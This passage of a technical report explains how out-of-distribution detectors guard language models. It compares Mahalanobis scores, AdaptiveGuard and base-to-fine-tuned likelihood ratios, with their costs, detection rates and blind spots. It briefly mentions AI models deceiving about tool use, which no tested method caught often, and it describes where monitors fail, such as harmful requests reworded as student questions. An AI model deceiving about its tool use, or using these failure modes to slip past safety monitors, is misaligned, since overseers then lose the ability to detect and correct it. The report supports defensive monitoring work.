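| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 32.0 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 36.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

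Adding the Mahalanobis score to the smallest guard helped more than switching to a guard almost five times as large. It also adds little memory or computation. Gemma 2's activations have 3,584 numbers, so the matrix takes 51 MB and scoring takes 13 million multiplications per conversation, while the guard itself needs about 9 billion per token. A kNN detector that stored the activations of all 85,000 conversations would need 1.2 GB. Perplexity takes much more computation because the second language model has to process every conversation too.

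The activations have to come from the fine-tuned guard. Activations from the pretrained Gemma model raised the average only from 38.8% to between 39.3% and 40.0%. A company therefore can't assume that the activations its main model already computes would work as well.

Most of the gain with Gemma came from a few kinds of failure. The share of jailbreaks caught rose from 46% to 65%, but the share of insecure code caught rose only from zero to 1.8%. No method caught 20% or more of the insecure code or of either kind of deception about tools.

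The detector also flags harmless texts that are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard combined with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard alone flagged none. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the system still caught 44.8% of the new failures. Twenty examples are probably enough because they add variance in the direction in which Swahili differs, which shortens the Mahalanobis distance.

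This result casts doubt on one of T3's successes. T3 separated toxic prompts in 14 languages from safe texts with an AUROC of about 98%, but Ganguly and colleagues describe the safe texts as English. A detector could get such a score partly by flagging text that isn't in English. The test would need harmless prompts in the same languages to rule this out.

### A smaller guard that keeps learning

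AdaptiveGuard uses a much smaller guard, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Its detector stores one mean for safe prompts, one for unsafe prompts and a shared covariance matrix, which take up 2.4 MB in total. Storing the embeddings of all 19,138 training prompts would take 59 MB.

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some unsafe. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and its precision of 96.8% implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. They had set the threshold so that only 1% of the training prompts exceeded it, so here too, new ID inputs look farther away than the ones used for fitting. The detector also had an advantage over T3, because its training included 17,176 other jailbreak prompts as examples of OOD data.

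AdaptiveGuard took 0.01 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.25 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard and 1.10 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Nearly all of this difference comes from the size of the guard model.

When the detector flags a prompt, the system updates the guard by training a small set of added weights. In the tests, the system typically needed two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new type of attack. But Yang and colleagues used only correctly detected jailbreaks for these updates. If 1% of the bank's messages were jailbreaks, the detector would flag about 96 jailbreaks and 344 ordinary prompts in every 10,000 messages. Someone would have to check the flagged prompts before each update, or the guard would learn to block ordinary customers.

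### Comparing a model with its base

A company that has fine-tuned a language model on its own texts can build a detector without storing any examples. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probability that the original base model gives a text with the probability that the fine-tuned one gives it:

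*S*(*x*) = *p*<sub>base</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>fine-tuned</sub>(*x*).

If the base model gives a lost-card question a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> and the bank's fine-tuned model gives it 10<sup>−12</sup>, the ratio is 10<sup>−8</sup>, which marks the question as familiar. If both models give the tomato question about 10<sup>−22</sup>, its ratio is about 1. Like FLatS, this method compares the ID data with general text.

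Dividing by the second probability corrects for text length. When long newsgroup posts were the in-distribution data and short film reviews were the out-of-distribution data, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the reviews higher probabilities. The probability alone therefore had an AUROC of 0.8%, while the ratio reached 100%.

The detector has to process every text a second time, using the base model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes as much arithmetic as searching tens of millions of stored embeddings. A separate base model of that size also takes up 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If the fine-tuning only added a small set of weights, the system can keep one copy of the model and switch those weights off for the second pass, which saves storage but not time.

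On near-OOD queries, the ratio did well when there were few intents. Its AUROC was 99.4% on ROSTD and 99.3% on Snips, compared with 99.8% and 97.8% for a Mahalanobis detector that used labels. On CLINC150, the ratio reached only 91.7%, while the Mahalanobis detector reached 98.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more there because the dataset has 150 intents. For the bank, with its many labelled intents, the Mahalanobis detector would need less compute and probably be more accurate.

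The ratio can also fail on short questions. With a model fine-tuned for mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 13% on general yes-or-no questions. Using the ratio for the model's answer instead raised this to 61%, but then the detector can no longer save the computation needed to generate an answer. On one set of spam text messages, the fine-tuned model's probability alone did better than the ratio (96.0% against 86.6%), perhaps because deliberate misspellings are improbable under both models.

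### Where safe and harmful texts overlap

Ganguly and colleagues also tested detectors on hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired answers in which people chose one and rejected the other. They treated the chosen answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3, the older OOD detectors and the guard models all had an AUROC of about 50%. The two answers in a pair may differ by a single word, and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95, which puts them less than 0.32 apart. Many of the chosen answers also contained profanity, so the "safe" data included much of what the detector was supposed to flag.

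No saving in storage or time affects this limit. Suppose that no region of the embedding space holds a share of the harmful texts that exceeds its share of the safe texts by more than *D*. A detector that flags a fraction *x* of the safe texts then catches at most *x* + *D* of the harmful ones, so its AUROC cannot exceed

½ + *D* − *D*²/2.

For *D* = 0.1, the maximum is 59.5%. This limit applies to any score computed from a text's embedding alone, whether the detector stores every example, a few atoms or a covariance matrix.

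A harmful request can still be distinguishable from safe ones when it sounds innocent. In the test with 46 harmful prompts, an attack method had reworded each request as a student's question, for example about a chemical reaction. T3 reached an AUROC of 98% with only 1,250 safe texts for reference. Ganguly and colleagues think the harmful intent still leaves unusual patterns in the wording. The detector may also have reacted to the student phrasing itself, in which case it would flag real students' questions too.

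An encoder that separates the texts better can reduce the overlap. For texts close to the boundary, Ganguly and colleagues suggest a second check by a model that reasons about what the sender wants. This takes much more computation per text, but the system would need it only for the doubtful ones. The second check can still fail, since a customer and a thief may ask the bank exactly the same question about withdrawal limits.
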